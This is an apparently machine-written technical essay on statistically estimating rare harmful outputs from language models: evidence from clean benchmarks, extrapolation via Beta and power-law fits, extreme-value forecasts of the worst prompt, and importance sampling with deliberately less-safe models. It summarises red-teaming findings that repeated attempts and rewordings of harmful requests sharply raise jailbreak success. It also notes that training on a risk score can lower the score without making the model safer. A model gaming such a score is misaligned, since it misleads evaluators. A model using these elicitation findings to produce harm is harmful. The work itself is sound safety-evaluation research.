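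**Λ₀ = [(1 − p)/(1 − rp)]ⁿ.**

Multiplying the earlier odds of an elevated rate by Λ₀ gives the new odds. AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. If p is 0.001 and r is 0.5, seeing no failures on any of them gives Λ₀ = 0.77. A developer who had thought the two rates equally likely would then put the chance of the elevated rate at 44%.

Reducing the odds to a fraction τ of their earlier value takes about −ln τ/(p(1 − r)) trials. Kaur's exact figures for r = 0.5 are below. The last row instead gives the number of trials at which a model with harm rate p would have less than a 5% chance of passing without a failure.

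| What the clean result achieves | p = 1% | p = 0.1% | p = 0.01% | p = 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halves the odds of the elevated rate | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| Cuts them tenfold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| Cuts them a hundredfold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |
| Leaves under a 5% chance of a false pass | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |

Kaur derives τ from how bad each of the two mistakes would be. If releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one, and the odds that the model is unsafe start even, the clean result has to cut those odds a hundredfold. AdvBench is too small to meet this standard even for a harm rate of 1%, although it is large enough to meet the tenfold standard.

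If a developer can run at most 100,000 trials, a clean result can halve the odds only when p is above about 1.4 × 10⁻⁵. Kaur concludes that below this boundary developers should stop asking for larger benchmarks and rely on other evidence. The boundary depends heavily on the assumptions. Requiring a hundredfold cut in the odds raises it to about 9.2 × 10⁻⁵, while allowing 1.3 million trials, the number of conversations that Williams and colleagues analysed, lowers it to about 1.1 × 10⁻⁶. A failure that occurs once in ten million messages is still below that boundary.

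Kaur also calculates when a clean result and a single failure carry equal evidence. The crossing rate is approximately

**p = ln(1/r)/(2n(1 − r)).**

For r = 0.5, the crossing rate is 0.00133 with 520 trials and 6.9 × 10⁻⁶ with 100,000. Below the crossing rate, a single failure is stronger evidence than a clean result. With 520 trials and p = 0.001, a single failure multiplies the odds of the elevated rate by 1.54, while a clean result multiplies them by 0.77. With 520 trials and p = 0.00001, a single failure provides 266 times as much evidence as a clean result, measured by the logarithm of the likelihood ratio.

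Above the crossing rate, a clean result is stronger evidence than a single failure, by a factor of 1.4 at p = 0.01. At that rate, both results favour the safer model, because a single failure is fewer than either model would have on average. In 520 trials, a model with the elevated rate would average 5.2 failures, and one with the acceptable rate would average 2.6. A single failure counts against the model only when p is below twice the crossing rate, or 0.0027 for AdvBench.

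Even then, one failure can at most double the odds when r is 0.5, because both hypotheses allow some harm. It is far stronger evidence that the model can produce the harmful output at all. If the testing procedure mistakenly reports a reproducible failure 1% of the time, a reproduced failure makes the odds that the model can produce the output 100 times higher. A test with no failures barely changes those odds, because a model that produces the output very rarely would usually pass too.

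These formulas also apply to skilled attackers, with p and rp replaced by the attackers' success rates against a dangerous model and an acceptable one. In Kaur's illustration, attack campaigns succeed 90% of the time against the dangerous model and 10% against the acceptable one, so one failed campaign gives as much evidence as about 4,400 clean benchmark prompts at p = 0.001. If the success rates were 90% and 85%, five failed campaigns would give less evidence than one failure does at 90% and 10%. A campaign counts as one trial, however many prompts it contains, because the attackers adapt each prompt to the earlier replies.

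All of this assumes roughly independent trials. Benchmark authors often write many prompts from one template, and a model that refuses one of them will probably refuse the others. Kaur's standard correction divides the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the average number of prompts per group and ρ is the correlation within a group. With groups of ten and a correlation of 0.1, AdvBench's 520 prompts are equivalent to about 274 independent ones. Kaur advises against putting this reduced number into the Clopper–Pearson formula, which requires a whole number of independent trials, and recommends modeling the dependence instead.

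For Claude 2, Anthropic sampled five replies to each of 328 prompts and reported that four prompts had at least one reply judged more harmful than a fixed refusal. Kaur computes an interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of such prompts. Anthropic's report does not give the number of harmful replies, so readers cannot calculate the mean harm rate or the variance between prompts. In nine public documents from AI developers, Kaur found only one result with exact numbers of both failures and trials.

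### Counting prompts that fail

A developer who samples several outputs per prompt can count the prompts that fail at least once. Each of these prompts has a harm rate Q above zero, so their share of all sampled prompts is a lower bound on the share with Q above zero. In the running example, a prompt with a harm rate of 0.1 has a 1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 65% chance of failing at least once in ten samples. With 1,000 prompts and ten samples each, about 65 of the 100 prompts with that harm rate fail. The Clopper–Pearson interval for 65 out of 1,000 runs from about 5% to 8%.

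The lower end of the interval is a certified bound because it allows for sampling error. But the interval is for the share of prompts that fail within ten samples, so its upper end does not bound the share with Q above zero, which is 10% in this example.

As with the two-moment bound at θ = 0, a developer needs a positive threshold for the result to mean much. The count can supply one. Let F be the share of prompts with at least two failures in ten samples, and let b be the chance of at least two failures for a prompt whose harm rate is exactly t. Prompts at or below t contribute to F at a rate of at most b, and the others at a rate of at most 1, so

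**P(Q > t) ≥ (F − b)/(1 − b).**

In the running example, F is 2.6%. At t = 0.005, b is 0.11% and counting gives a floor of 2.5%, compared with 2.7% from the Cantelli form with the true mean and variance. At t = 0.02, which is above the mean, counting gives 1.0% and the companion bound gives only 0.08%. Ten samples per prompt provide information about the distribution beyond its mean and variance. Replacing F with the lower end of its interval accounts for sampling error and gives a certified floor of about 1.6% at t = 0.005.

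Repeated sampling also produces more false alarms. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless reply in a thousand, about 1% of harmless prompts (about 9 of the 900 in the running example) will appear to fail at least once in ten samples. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), every request had at least one successful jailbreak in 100 tries according to a keyword check, but only about 42% did on manual inspection.

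### Prompts that have not failed yet

Counting does much worse with few samples per prompt. With two samples each, a prompt with a harm rate of 0.1 has only a 19% chance of failing, so about 19 of the 1,000 prompts fail, or 1.9%. The Paley–Zygmund bound at θ = 0, computed from the true moments, is still 10%. The best argument for using the variance is that it lets a developer infer that some prompts could fail but have not yet done so.

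Ecologists make the same inference about species. Chao and Colwell (2017), in *Thirty years of progeny from Chao's inequality*, describe a lower bound on the number of species that a survey has missed. Anne Chao derived it in 1987 for estimating the size of an animal population from repeated captures. In terms of prompts, let T be the number of samples per prompt, f₁ the number of prompts with exactly one failure and f₂ the number with exactly two. The number of prompts that could fail but have not is at least

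**((T − 1)/T) × f₁²/(2f₂),**

where f₁ and f₂ stand for their expected values. The proof uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, as the proof of the Paley–Zygmund bound does. The square of the expected number of single failures can be no larger than a constant times the product of the expected numbers of prompts with no failures and with two. If single failures are common and double failures rare, many more prompts must be waiting to fail.

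In the running example with two samples per prompt, 18 prompts fail once and one fails twice, on average. The formula gives ½ × 18²/2 = 81 prompts that can fail but did not. Adding the 19 that failed gives 100, exactly the number with a positive harm rate.

The agreement with the Paley–Zygmund bound follows from the algebra. With N prompts and two samples each, f₁ has expected value 2N(μ − m₂) and f₂ has expected value Nm₂. The number of unseen prompts is then at least N(μ − m₂)²/m₂, and the number of seen ones is N(2μ − m₂). The sum simplifies to Nμ²/m₂, which is N times the Paley–Zygmund bound at θ = 0. A developer can therefore calculate the two-moment bound by counting both single and double failures. With only one double failure expected, however, the estimate is very noisy.

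Tests of real models also miss many such prompts. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) reports that with three samples per prompt at temperature 0, several models had no failures on a large majority of prompts and looked robust. In *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026), Qwen2.5-7B failed at least once on 36 of 313 harmful requests with five replies per request, and on 57 with 25 replies. When the system prompt included a basic safety instruction, the count rose from 4 to 6. Under a second scoring method, it rose from 34 to 50 without the instruction and from 8 to 16 with it.

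A developer who prefers observed failures to inferred ones can keep sampling. In the running example, 50 samples per prompt would expose more than 99 of the 100 prompts on average. If each prompt's harm rate were 0.001 instead of 0.1, 50 samples would expose only about five. Exposing 99 would then take about 4,600 samples per prompt.

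## The case for modelling the shape of the tail

Users of a large deployment can try each prompt more times than any developer can sample it. A developer who samples each prompt 100 times has to extrapolate to estimate what 1,000 or a million tries would expose. The mean and variance are poor guides for this because they depend mostly on prompts with fairly high harm rates, while the results of many repeated tries depend on the prompts with the lowest rates.

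A deployment also contains many more prompts than a test, and the test probably missed the most dangerous one. Researchers have fitted curves for both purposes.

### Equal moments, different long-run risk

The Beta distribution has parameters α and β. Its density at a harm rate q is proportional to q^(α−1) × (1 − q)^(β−1), and its mean is α/(α + β). If α is below 1, the density rises without limit as q approaches zero, so a large share of prompts have very low harm rates.

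In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng and colleagues simulate a beta distribution with α = 0.4 and β = 4. Its mean is 0.0909 and its second moment is 0.0236, so the Paley–Zygmund bound at θ = 0 is 0.0909²/0.0236, or 35%. The bound is exact for a population with the same mean and variance in which 35% of prompts have a harm rate of 0.26 and the rest have a rate of 0.

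Suppose a tester tries every prompt N times. The expected share of prompts that fail at least once is 1 − E[(1 − Q)^N]. For one try this is μ, and for two it is 2μ − m₂, so populations with the same first two moments give the same result. For three or more tries, the result also depends on higher moments. The table adds a third population with the same mean and variance, in which 1.8% of prompts always produce harm and the rest have a rate of 0.074.

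| Tries per prompt | 35% at 0.26, the rest at 0 | Beta(0.4, 4) | 1.8% at 1, the rest at 0.074 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1% | 9.1% | 9.1% |
| 2 | 15.8% | 15.8% | 15.8% |
| 10 | 33.3% | 40.7% | 54.5% |
| 100 | 35.1% | 73.6% | over 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 35.1% | 89.4% | practically 100% |
| 1,000,000 | 35.1% | 99.3% | practically 100% |

The outer columns are the lowest and highest shares that any population with these moments can have. The proof again uses parabolas. One parabola touches the curve 1 − (1 − q)^N at 0.26, meets it at 0 and stays below it everywhere else, while another touches it at 0.074, meets it at 1 and stays above. The general form of the lower limit is

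**share failing within N tries ≥ (μ²/m₂) × [1 − (1 − m₂/μ)^N].**

After 1,000 tries, the mean and variance are compatible with anything from 35% to nearly 100%. (If the zeros in the first population were tiny positive rates such as 10⁻⁹, the share would still be about 35% after a million tries.)

### How the Beta model extrapolates

A prompt with harm rate Q gets through N tries without a failure with probability (1 − Q)^N, which is close to e^(−NQ) when Q is small. The prompts without a failure are therefore mostly those with harm rates below about 1/N. Near zero, the Beta density is proportional to q^(α−1), so the share of prompts below 1/N is proportional to N^(−α). Averaging (1 − Q)^N over the whole distribution also gives the constant. For large N,

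**share with no failure yet ≈ [Γ(α + β)/Γ(β)] × N^(−α),**

where Γ is the gamma function, an extension of the factorial to non-integers. For Beta(0.4, 4) the constant is 1.69, and at N = 1,000 the formula gives 1.69 × 0.063, or 10.7%. Each tenfold increase in tries leaves 40% of the remaining prompts still without a failure.

The parameter α sets how fast the share falls as the number of tries grows. In Feng and colleagues' experiments, the fitted α ranged from 0.15 to 1.44. With ten times as many tries, 71% of the prompts that had not yet produced a failure still produce none at the low end of that range, compared with only 4% at the high end. A ranking based on single tries can therefore reverse as tries increase. One automated method of generating attempts had a lower success rate than another on the first try but overtook it by the fifteenth.

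The power law doesn't require a Beta distribution. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) examines repeated attempts at maths problems and harmful requests. For any single problem, the chance that every attempt fails falls exponentially with the number of attempts, but the average of that chance over problems followed a power law. The paper proves that the average follows a power law with exponent b if the density of success rates q near zero behaves like q^(b−1) and, under mild conditions, only then. The power law comes from the problems with tiny success rates, which remain unsolved long after the others. For Llama 3 8B, however, the average fell faster than any power law on harmful requests, because every request succeeded within the number of attempts sampled, leaving no such group with tiny success rates.

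The mean and variance contain almost no information about the distribution of harm rates near zero. In Beta(0.4, 4), 12% of prompts have harm rates below 0.001. Setting those rates to zero would lower the mean only from 0.09091 to 0.09087 and barely change the second moment. But with repeated sampling, the share of prompts that eventually fail would approach 88% instead of 100%.

### How accurate the Beta forecasts have been

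Feng and colleagues tested their method, SABER, on 159 harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark. They used all 12 combinations of three automated methods of generating attempts, two target models (Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-4.1-mini) and two judges. They made 10,000 attempts at each request, applied SABER to a random 100 of them, and compared its forecast for 1,000 attempts with the full data. The wording of a request could change between attempts, so each harm rate is an average over wordings.

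The simplest forecast takes each request's observed failure rate and puts it into 1 − (1 − q)^N. It is too low because a request with no failures in 100 attempts gets a rate of zero, and the forecast then assumes that it will never fail. SABER instead finds the α and β that make the observed counts of failures most likely, with allowance for the noise in each count. Its best-performing version uses only α from this fit, together with A, the share of requests that failed within the first n attempts:

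**forecast for N attempts = 1 − (1 − A) × (n/N)^α.**

With the Beta(0.4, 4) figures from the table, A is 73.6% at n = 100. The forecast for 1,000 attempts is 1 − 0.264 × 0.398 = 89.5%, close to the exact 89.4%.

In the real tests, SABER's forecasts missed by 1.66 percentage points on average, and the simple forecasts missed by 12.04. (The paper's introduction gives SABER's error as 1.25, but the 12 errors in its results table average 1.66.) Nine of the 12 forecasts were too low and two were too high. The largest miss was a forecast of 82.5% when the true share was 88.6%. SABER's average error is impressive, but the forecasts cover only a tenfold increase in attempts.

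The Beta distribution passed a goodness-of-fit test in nine of the 12 combinations, was marginal in one and failed in two. Feng and colleagues attribute the failures to unusually many requests with rates near 0 or 1. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) applied the model to other data and also found that some requests succeeded on nearly every attempt, while many never succeeded in 100. A single Beta distribution did not fit those data. Feng and colleagues describe an extension in which a fraction π of requests can never succeed and the Beta distribution covers the rest. The share of requests that eventually succeed then levels off at 1 − π. A developer who uses this extension must estimate π from requests that have not succeeded yet, and a request that can never succeed looks the same as one that succeeds once in a million attempts.

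*Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) compared several forecasting methods on coding problems, maths problems and the harmful requests in AdvBench, with 10,000 attempts at each item. The most common method, fitting a straight line to the success rate on logarithmic axes, often predicted rates above 100%. An earlier curve-fitting method from Schaeffer and colleagues consistently underestimated success rates for large numbers of attempts. The most accurate method fitted a Beta distribution directly to the counts, as SABER does, and took more samples from the hardest items.

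Kazdan and colleagues also show that, as the number of attempts at a fixed set of items grows, the fit converges to the best-fitting Beta distribution, whose forecast may still differ from the true success rate. Their data also cannot test the forecasts for success rates below about one in 10,000.

### Forecasting the most dangerous prompt

Jones and colleagues use the harm rates of m tested prompts to forecast the highest harm rate among n new prompts, where n is much larger than m.

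A developer who computes the moments from the tested prompts cannot use the two-moment bounds to show that a prompt more dangerous than the worst tested one exists. For thresholds above the mean, the companion bound is positive only when the threshold is below m₂/μ. Here m₂/μ is a weighted average of the tested prompts' harm rates, so it can't exceed the highest of them.

The forecast starts with an estimate of each tested prompt's harm rate p, which is informative even when no sampled output was harmful. Jones and colleagues convert it into a score,

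**ψ = −log(−log p),**

using natural logarithms. The score rises with p and spreads out the tiny probabilities. A harm rate of 10⁻¹² has a score of −3.3, 10⁻⁶ has −2.6, 0.01 has −1.5 and 0.5 has 0.4.

They then rank the scores. The highest of m scores represents roughly one prompt in m, the second highest two in m, and so on. Let S be the share of prompts above a given score. Jones and colleagues fit a straight line, log S = aψ + b, to the ten highest scores by least squares. Setting S to 1/n and solving for the score gives

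**ψ(n) = −(log n + b)/a,**

and p = exp(−exp(−ψ)) converts the result back into a harm rate. The slope a is negative because higher scores are rarer.

On this line, each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies log p by the same factor. Suppose that in a test of 1,000 prompts the line puts the one-in-100 harm rate at 10⁻⁸ and the one-in-1,000 rate at 10⁻⁶. The exponent goes from −8 to −6, a factor of 0.75, so the forecast is 10⁻⁴·⁵ for the one-in-10,000 rate and 10⁻³·⁴, or about 0.0004, for the one-in-100,000 rate. A developer can also start with a harm rate and use the line to forecast the behaviour frequency, which is how often prompts exceed that rate. In this example, about one prompt in 1.7 billion would have a harm rate above 0.1.

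The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima. Under fairly general conditions, the distribution of the maximum of many independent draws approaches one of three families. For one of them, the Gumbel family, log S becomes nearly linear at high scores. Jones and colleagues assume that harm scores belong to this family. They support the assumption partly by analogy with the scaling laws for training language models, in which the logarithm of the loss falls steadily with more training.

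They tested the forecasts on 19 kinds of dangerous information, with 100 to 1,000 test prompts and up to 90,000 simulated deployment prompts for the worst-prompt forecasts. They also built a baseline from the mean and standard deviation of all the scores, assuming the scores follow a normal distribution. The table gives the average error in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means a forecast is off by a factor of ten.

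| Quantity forecast | Line through the ten highest scores | Normal curve from mean and standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Harm rate of the worst prompt | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of prompts above a threshold | 0.76 to 0.84 | 3.31 to 4.04 |
| Chance of at least one harmful output (1,000 test prompts) | 1.3 | 2.5 |

For the worst prompt, the line was off by a factor of about 50 on average and the baseline by about 250. The line underestimated the harm rate 34% of the time, and the baseline did so 72% of the time. When the test grew from 100 to 1,000 prompts, the baseline's error in forecasting the share above a threshold rose from 3.31 to 4.04. The extra prompts presumably improved its fit to ordinary scores without correcting the wrong shape at the top.

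These results show that a developer who wants a forecast should fit the curve to the highest scores instead of the whole distribution. They aren't direct evidence against the two-moment bound, because the baseline uses the moments of the scores rather than of the harm rates and adds an assumption about shape that the bound avoids.

Most of the experiments also measured a substitute for harm. Jones and colleagues computed the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, or of a keyword within it, because the model's token probabilities give these directly. But a model can express the same dangerous information in many other ways. In a smaller experiment, they sampled 100 or 500 replies to each of 10,000 prompts and checked for a keyword anywhere in the reply. The average error for the worst prompt was only 0.17 powers of ten, and the forecasts correctly predicted whether that prompt's rate would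 exceed 0.5 in 75% of cases. This measure is closer to real harm but takes far more compute. The importance sampling used by Angell and colleagues can supply harm rates for such forecasts with less compute.

### Where the straight line fails

Ten points are few for an extrapolation over several orders of magnitude. If the one-in-100 harm rate in the earlier example were 10⁻⁷ instead of 10⁻⁸, the forecast for one prompt in 100,000 would fall from 0.0004 to 0.00004. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that their forecasts are sensitive to which prompts are in the test. They also assume that test and deployment prompts come from the same distribution, although attackers adapt to the model. Their simulated deployments were at most about a thousand times as large as the test.

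Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, traced some of the error to noise in the highest test scores. With ten points, this noise tends to make forecasts too high, which fits Jones and colleagues' finding that the line underestimated only 34% of the time.

Curvature makes the forecast too high if scores level off as prompts get rarer, and too low if they keep rising faster than the line. Scores can have a heavy tail in this sense even though harm rates, which can't exceed 1, always have finite variance.

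The most dangerous error occurs when deployment contains a rare kind of prompt that is missing from the test. Schwarzer and Niekum give the example of a model that is likely to comply with a dangerous request on one prompt in a hundred million. A test of a million prompts would probably contain no such prompt, but a deployment of ten billion would contain about a hundred. If the model's scores on common prompts barely predict its scores on rare ones, no forecasting method that uses only common prompts will work.

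Schwarzer and Niekum also tested the forecast on real user prompts that the WildChat dataset marks as toxic. They measured the probability of a mild behaviour, beginning a reply with an offensive word. With 44 test prompts, the forecast was too low for all eleven models at some deployment sizes. At the worst size for each model, the median shortfall ranged from a factor of 5 to a factor of 246, with no clear trend in model size. However, 44 prompts is a very small test, and the ten highest scores make up almost a quarter of it. With 5,000 test prompts and 50,000 deployment prompts, the average forecast was too high for four of the five other scores they tested, including reply length and toxicity. They suspect that these scores level off near an upper limit, but their further checks were inconclusive.

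Their own remedy is to fine-tune the model to reduce the forecast error itself. In two artificial settings, this cut the squared error by factors of 14 and about 60. On the toxic WildChat prompts, the first attempt ruined the models' ordinary replies, many of which became strings of asterisks. A gentler version left the replies normal and cut the squared error by a factor of 3.2. As Schwarzer and Niekum warn, training a model on a risk score can make the score a worse measure of risk, because the model may lower it without becoming safer.

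### Why a forecast is not a guarantee

Defenders of the two-moment bound can reply that a fitted curve guarantees nothing if its shape is wrong. A Beta distribution fitted to the mean and variance of the running example (α = 0.1, β = 9.9) predicts that 37% of prompts will fail within 1,000 tries and 69% within a million, but the true share never exceeds 10%, which is also the Paley–Zygmund bound at θ = 0. If the true distribution were Beta(0.4, 4), the fitted curve would be right and the bound of 35% would be far too low. If the moments are correct, the bound is never too high, but a fitted curve can err in either direction.

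A goodness-of-fit test may not reveal the problem. In the Beta(0.4, 4) example, suppose the 12% of requests with rates below 0.001 really have a rate of zero. In a test of SABER's size, with 159 requests and 100 tries each, about 0.5 fewer requests would fail on average. No statistical test could reliably detect so small a difference, but over a million tries the zero rates would lower the share of requests that fail from 99.3% to 88%. SABER's confidence intervals don't cover this risk either, because they allow for sampling error in α but assume that the Beta model is correct.

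The lower limit for N tries gives a partial check on a fitted curve. If the curve's forecast falls below this limit, either the curve or the moments must be wrong. The upper limit is a less useful check because it is close to 100% after 100 tries in the Beta(0.4, 4) example.

Forecasts are still useful for decisions that don't require a guarantee. Jones and colleagues used theirs to choose whether a cheap model or a more capable, expensive one should generate test prompts on a fixed budget. Their forecast-based choice was right 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the model that won more often. When the two options differed by more than a factor of 100 in the highest harm rate they found, it was right 79% of the time. A wrong choice wastes part of a testing budget, which is much less harmful than releasing a model because a fitted tail underestimated its risk.

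## The case for sampling deliberately towards harm

Fitting a curve to test results doesn't add any observations. After 1,000 harmless replies, a developer still can't tell a prompt with a harm rate of 1 in 10,000 from one with a rate of 1 in a billion. Researchers who study rare events therefore change the sampling to make harmful replies common enough to observe, then correct their estimates for that change.

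### Reweighting replies from a less safe model

The standard technique is importance sampling. The developer draws replies from a proposal model, here a less safe variant of the model under test. A harmless reply counts as zero. A harmful reply x counts as its weight, w(x) = p(x)/q(x), where p(x) is its probability under the original model and q(x) its probability under the proposal. The estimate of the harm rate is the average over k sampled replies:

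**estimate of Q = (1/k) × (sum of the weights of the harmful replies).**

On average, each harmful reply contributes q(x) × p(x)/q(x) = p(x), and these contributions add up to Q. The estimate is therefore unbiased, as long as the proposal can produce every harmful reply that the original can. A developer can repeat this for many prompts and average the results to estimate μ. Averaging the product of two independent estimates for each prompt estimates m₂.

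Suppose the original model gives harmful replies to a prompt with probability 0.0001 and the proposal does so with probability 0.5, with the same mix of harmful replies. Every harmful reply then has a weight of 0.0002. With 100 samples from the proposal, the standard error is 10% of the true rate. Ordinary sampling would need about a million samples to get the same standard error.

An ideal proposal would produce only harmful replies, in the same proportions as the original. Every weight would equal Q, so one sample would be enough to find it. But building this proposal would require knowing Q, so developers have to use an approximation.

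### How a few large weights can ruin an estimate

A proposal can produce plenty of harm and still be a poor choice. Suppose the original model's harmful replies are half direct and half hedged with warnings, and the proposal almost always drops the warnings:

| Reply | Probability under the original | Probability under the proposal | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful and direct | 0.00005 | 0.5 | 0.0001 |
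| Harmful and hedged | 0.00005 | 0.000001 | 50 |
| Harmless | 0.9999 | about 0.5 | about 2 (counts as zero) |

A test of 1,000 samples has a 99.9% chance of containing no hedged replies. The estimate is then about 0.00005, half the true rate, and the observed weights vary so little that the usual 95% interval runs from about 0.000047 to 0.000053 and excludes the true rate. In the remaining 0.1% of tests, a hedged reply raises the estimate to about 0.05, which is 500 times too high. The average over many tests is correct, but no single test gives an estimate close to it. The estimate's variance is 25 times that of ordinary sampling.

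Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, prove that in a fairly general setting the necessary sample size is about exp(D), where D is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. To calculate D here, take the ratio of each harmful reply's probability under the ideal proposal to its probability under the actual proposal, then average the logarithm of that ratio over the original model's harmful replies. In the example D is 6.6, which suggests about 700 samples, far too few to include a hedged reply. Logarithms dampen the influence of rare, large weights, as *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) explains. The chi-squared divergence, which *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (2016) uses, averages the ratios themselves and gives about 250,000 samples.

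Drawing half of the replies from the original model would limit every weight to 2. In the example, this lowers the variance only to about that of ordinary sampling. *Advances in Importance Sampling* (2021) describes another remedy, which is to replace every weight above a chosen maximum with that maximum. This makes the estimate too low on average, which is acceptable for a lower bound.

The developer can get a certified bound even without a maximum. The estimate is never negative and its average is Q, so by Markov's inequality it exceeds 20Q at most 5% of the time. One twentieth of the estimate is then a lower bound on Q with 95% confidence, however bad the proposal, as long as the developer chose the proposal before drawing the samples. In the example, this bound would usually be about 0.0000025, a fortieth of Q, while an ordinary test of 1,000 samples would usually give a bound of zero.

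### Evidence from harmful requests

Angell and colleagues make their proposal by shifting the model's internal activations so that it refuses less. To bring it closer to the original, they mix the two models' probabilities at each token and switch to the original model after a set number of tokens. Mixing ensures that the proposal can produce every reply the original can, but it doesn't keep the weights small. With equal shares, each token can at most double the weight, so 100 tokens could multiply it by up to 2¹⁰⁰, about 10³⁰. Switching after ten tokens would lower that limit to 1,024.

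They choose the settings by minimising the KL divergence, which they estimate from samples for 10% of the requests. The weakness, as the example illustrates, is that a kind of harm that never appears in those samples has no effect on the choice.

In the tests described earlier, the share of the 313 requests with at least one harmful reply rose from 1.6% under greedy decoding to 74.0% with 10,000 ordinary samples per request for Llama-3.1-8B. It rose from 1.0% to 27.1% for Phi-4 and from 16.6% to 99.5% for Llama-3.2-1B. These increases combine the effects of random sampling and of drawing more samples. A judge that wrongly flagged one reply in 10,000 would flag at least one reply for 63% of requests even if every reply were safe. But the judge used in these tests flagged any reply for only 17.9% of requests to Olmo-3-7B, so false alarms probably don't explain most of Llama-3.1-8B's 74.0%.

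Importance sampling matched the results of these large tests with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. Angell and colleagues report that 500 samples are enough to estimate a rate of about 1 in 10,000. They tested sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) and invented facts with 20 harmless questions each. On both, importance sampling was at least as accurate as ordinary sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was larger for the rarer behaviour.

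The evidence is weaker for very rare harm. Angell and colleagues left out requests that produced no harm in 10,000 ordinary samples. A request with a true rate of 1 in 100,000 has about a 10% chance of staying in the comparison, and if it does, its estimate from ordinary sampling is at least ten times too high. Ordinary sampling on this scale also cannot check an estimate as small as the 5 × 10⁻¹² for one question to Phi-4.

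The finding that ordinary rewording can change harm rates by orders of magnitude has better support. For 100 of the requests, Angell and colleagues drew 100 ordinary samples for the original wording and for the rewrite with the highest estimated harm rate. The share of requests with a harmful reply rose from 11% to 61% for Llama-3.1-8B, from 5% to 31% for Phi-4 and from 17% to 64% for Qwen2.5-7B. These counts don't depend on weights, but they compare each original with the worst of 25 rewrites, so a typical rewrite would change the rate less.

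### How new the "unseen" queries were

Angell and colleagues also used their estimates to forecast the chance that at least one of n new prompts has a harm rate above a threshold τ. The forecast is 1 − F(τ)ⁿ, where F(τ) is the share of tested prompts with a harm rate at or below τ. The forecasts closely matched the results on "unseen" queries.

However, the data consisted of 25 rewrites of each of 309 requests, or 7,725 prompts. Angell and colleagues put a random 30% in the test set and 70% in the simulated deployment, and they don't report keeping rewrites of the same request together. With a random split, the chance that a given request has no rewrite in the test set is 0.7²⁵, or about 1 in 7,500, so there is about a 96% chance that the test set included at least one rewrite of every request.

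The forecast therefore applied to new wordings of requests the test had already covered. That is still informative because wording matters so much, but it is weak evidence about new requests. Keeping all rewrites of a request in the same set would have given a stronger test. The formula also cannot forecast anything worse than the worst tested prompt, because F(τ) is 1 for any τ above that prompt's rate, which makes the forecast zero. Extreme-value forecasting avoids this limit by assuming a shape for the tail.

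### Guiding the original model's own samples

A developer can also steer the sampling without an unsafe model. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) generate many replies in parallel and pause at intervals to sort the unfinished ones into groups. They copy replies in small groups and drop some in large ones, keeping each group's total weight the same. For example, if 2 of 100 equally weighted unfinished replies look likely to become harmful, the method might turn them into 50 copies with a weight of 0.0004 each, and cut the other 98 to 50 with a weight of 0.0196 each. The estimate is the sum of the harmful replies' weights. Poor grouping increases its variance but doesn't bias it. The best versions group replies by the model's activations early on and by the judge's score later.

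In one test, a small story-writing model produced toxic text with a probability of about 0.000012. With 14,336 samples per run, the best version had less than half the variance of ordinary sampling. The method of Angell and colleagues had 1.6 times the variance of ordinary sampling, calculated in the same way from its reported spread. Yet it returned zero in about 11% of runs, while ordinary sampling would do so in about 84%. A typical run was therefore more informative, but occasional large weights increased the variance. The reference value is based on about 13 toxic replies in a million, so it is too uncertain to establish which method's average was closest to the truth.

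For three harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, Liu and colleagues report average errors of 14 to 26% for their best version and 31 to 129% for the method of Angell and colleagues. But in two of the three cases, the supposedly less safe proposal gave harmful replies less often than the original model. With a better proposal, the method of Angell and colleagues might have had the smaller errors.

The methods also differ in how well their samples can be reused when the definition of harm changes. Liu and colleagues reused their old samples after widening their definition of toxicity, which raised the true rate from 0.000044 to 0.00029. The estimates from their activation-guided versions were off by 1 to 2%, while the estimate from the unsafe proposal was 58% too low. A proposal designed for one kind of harm rarely produces other kinds, such as the hedged replies in the earlier example.

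### Adding up exact probabilities

Tree search avoids sampling error by adding up the model's probabilities for harmful branches. Nazeri and colleagues compared it with ordinary sampling on four prompts, with 1,000 generated tokens per run. Sampling produced no harmful outputs, so the lower end of the Clopper–Pearson interval was zero every time. Tree search gave a positive lower bound in 38 of 40 combinations of prompt and sampling settings.

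Most of these bounds were tiny. The lowest positive one was about 4 × 10⁻³⁴, which is hardly more useful than knowing that every output has a non-zero probability. The highest, about one in 750,000, could matter in a large deployment. A low bound doesn't mean harm is rare. In one case the search gave a lower bound of 2 × 10⁻¹⁴, while the upper end of the Clopper–Pearson interval, from only about a dozen replies, was 26%.

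The method assumes that once a partial reply is harmful, it stays harmful whatever follows. This is true if the judge only looks for forbidden words, as it did in most of the experiments. A judge that reads the whole reply might change its verdict if the model starts to comply and then refuses. The total could then overstate the harm rate and would no longer be a valid lower bound.

*BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) also computes an upper bound. At each step, its program explores the most probable unfinished reply. If it has found harmful replies with a total probability of 0.12 and harmless ones with a total of 0.70, the remaining 0.18 could be harmful or harmless, so the harm rate is between 0.12 and 0.30.

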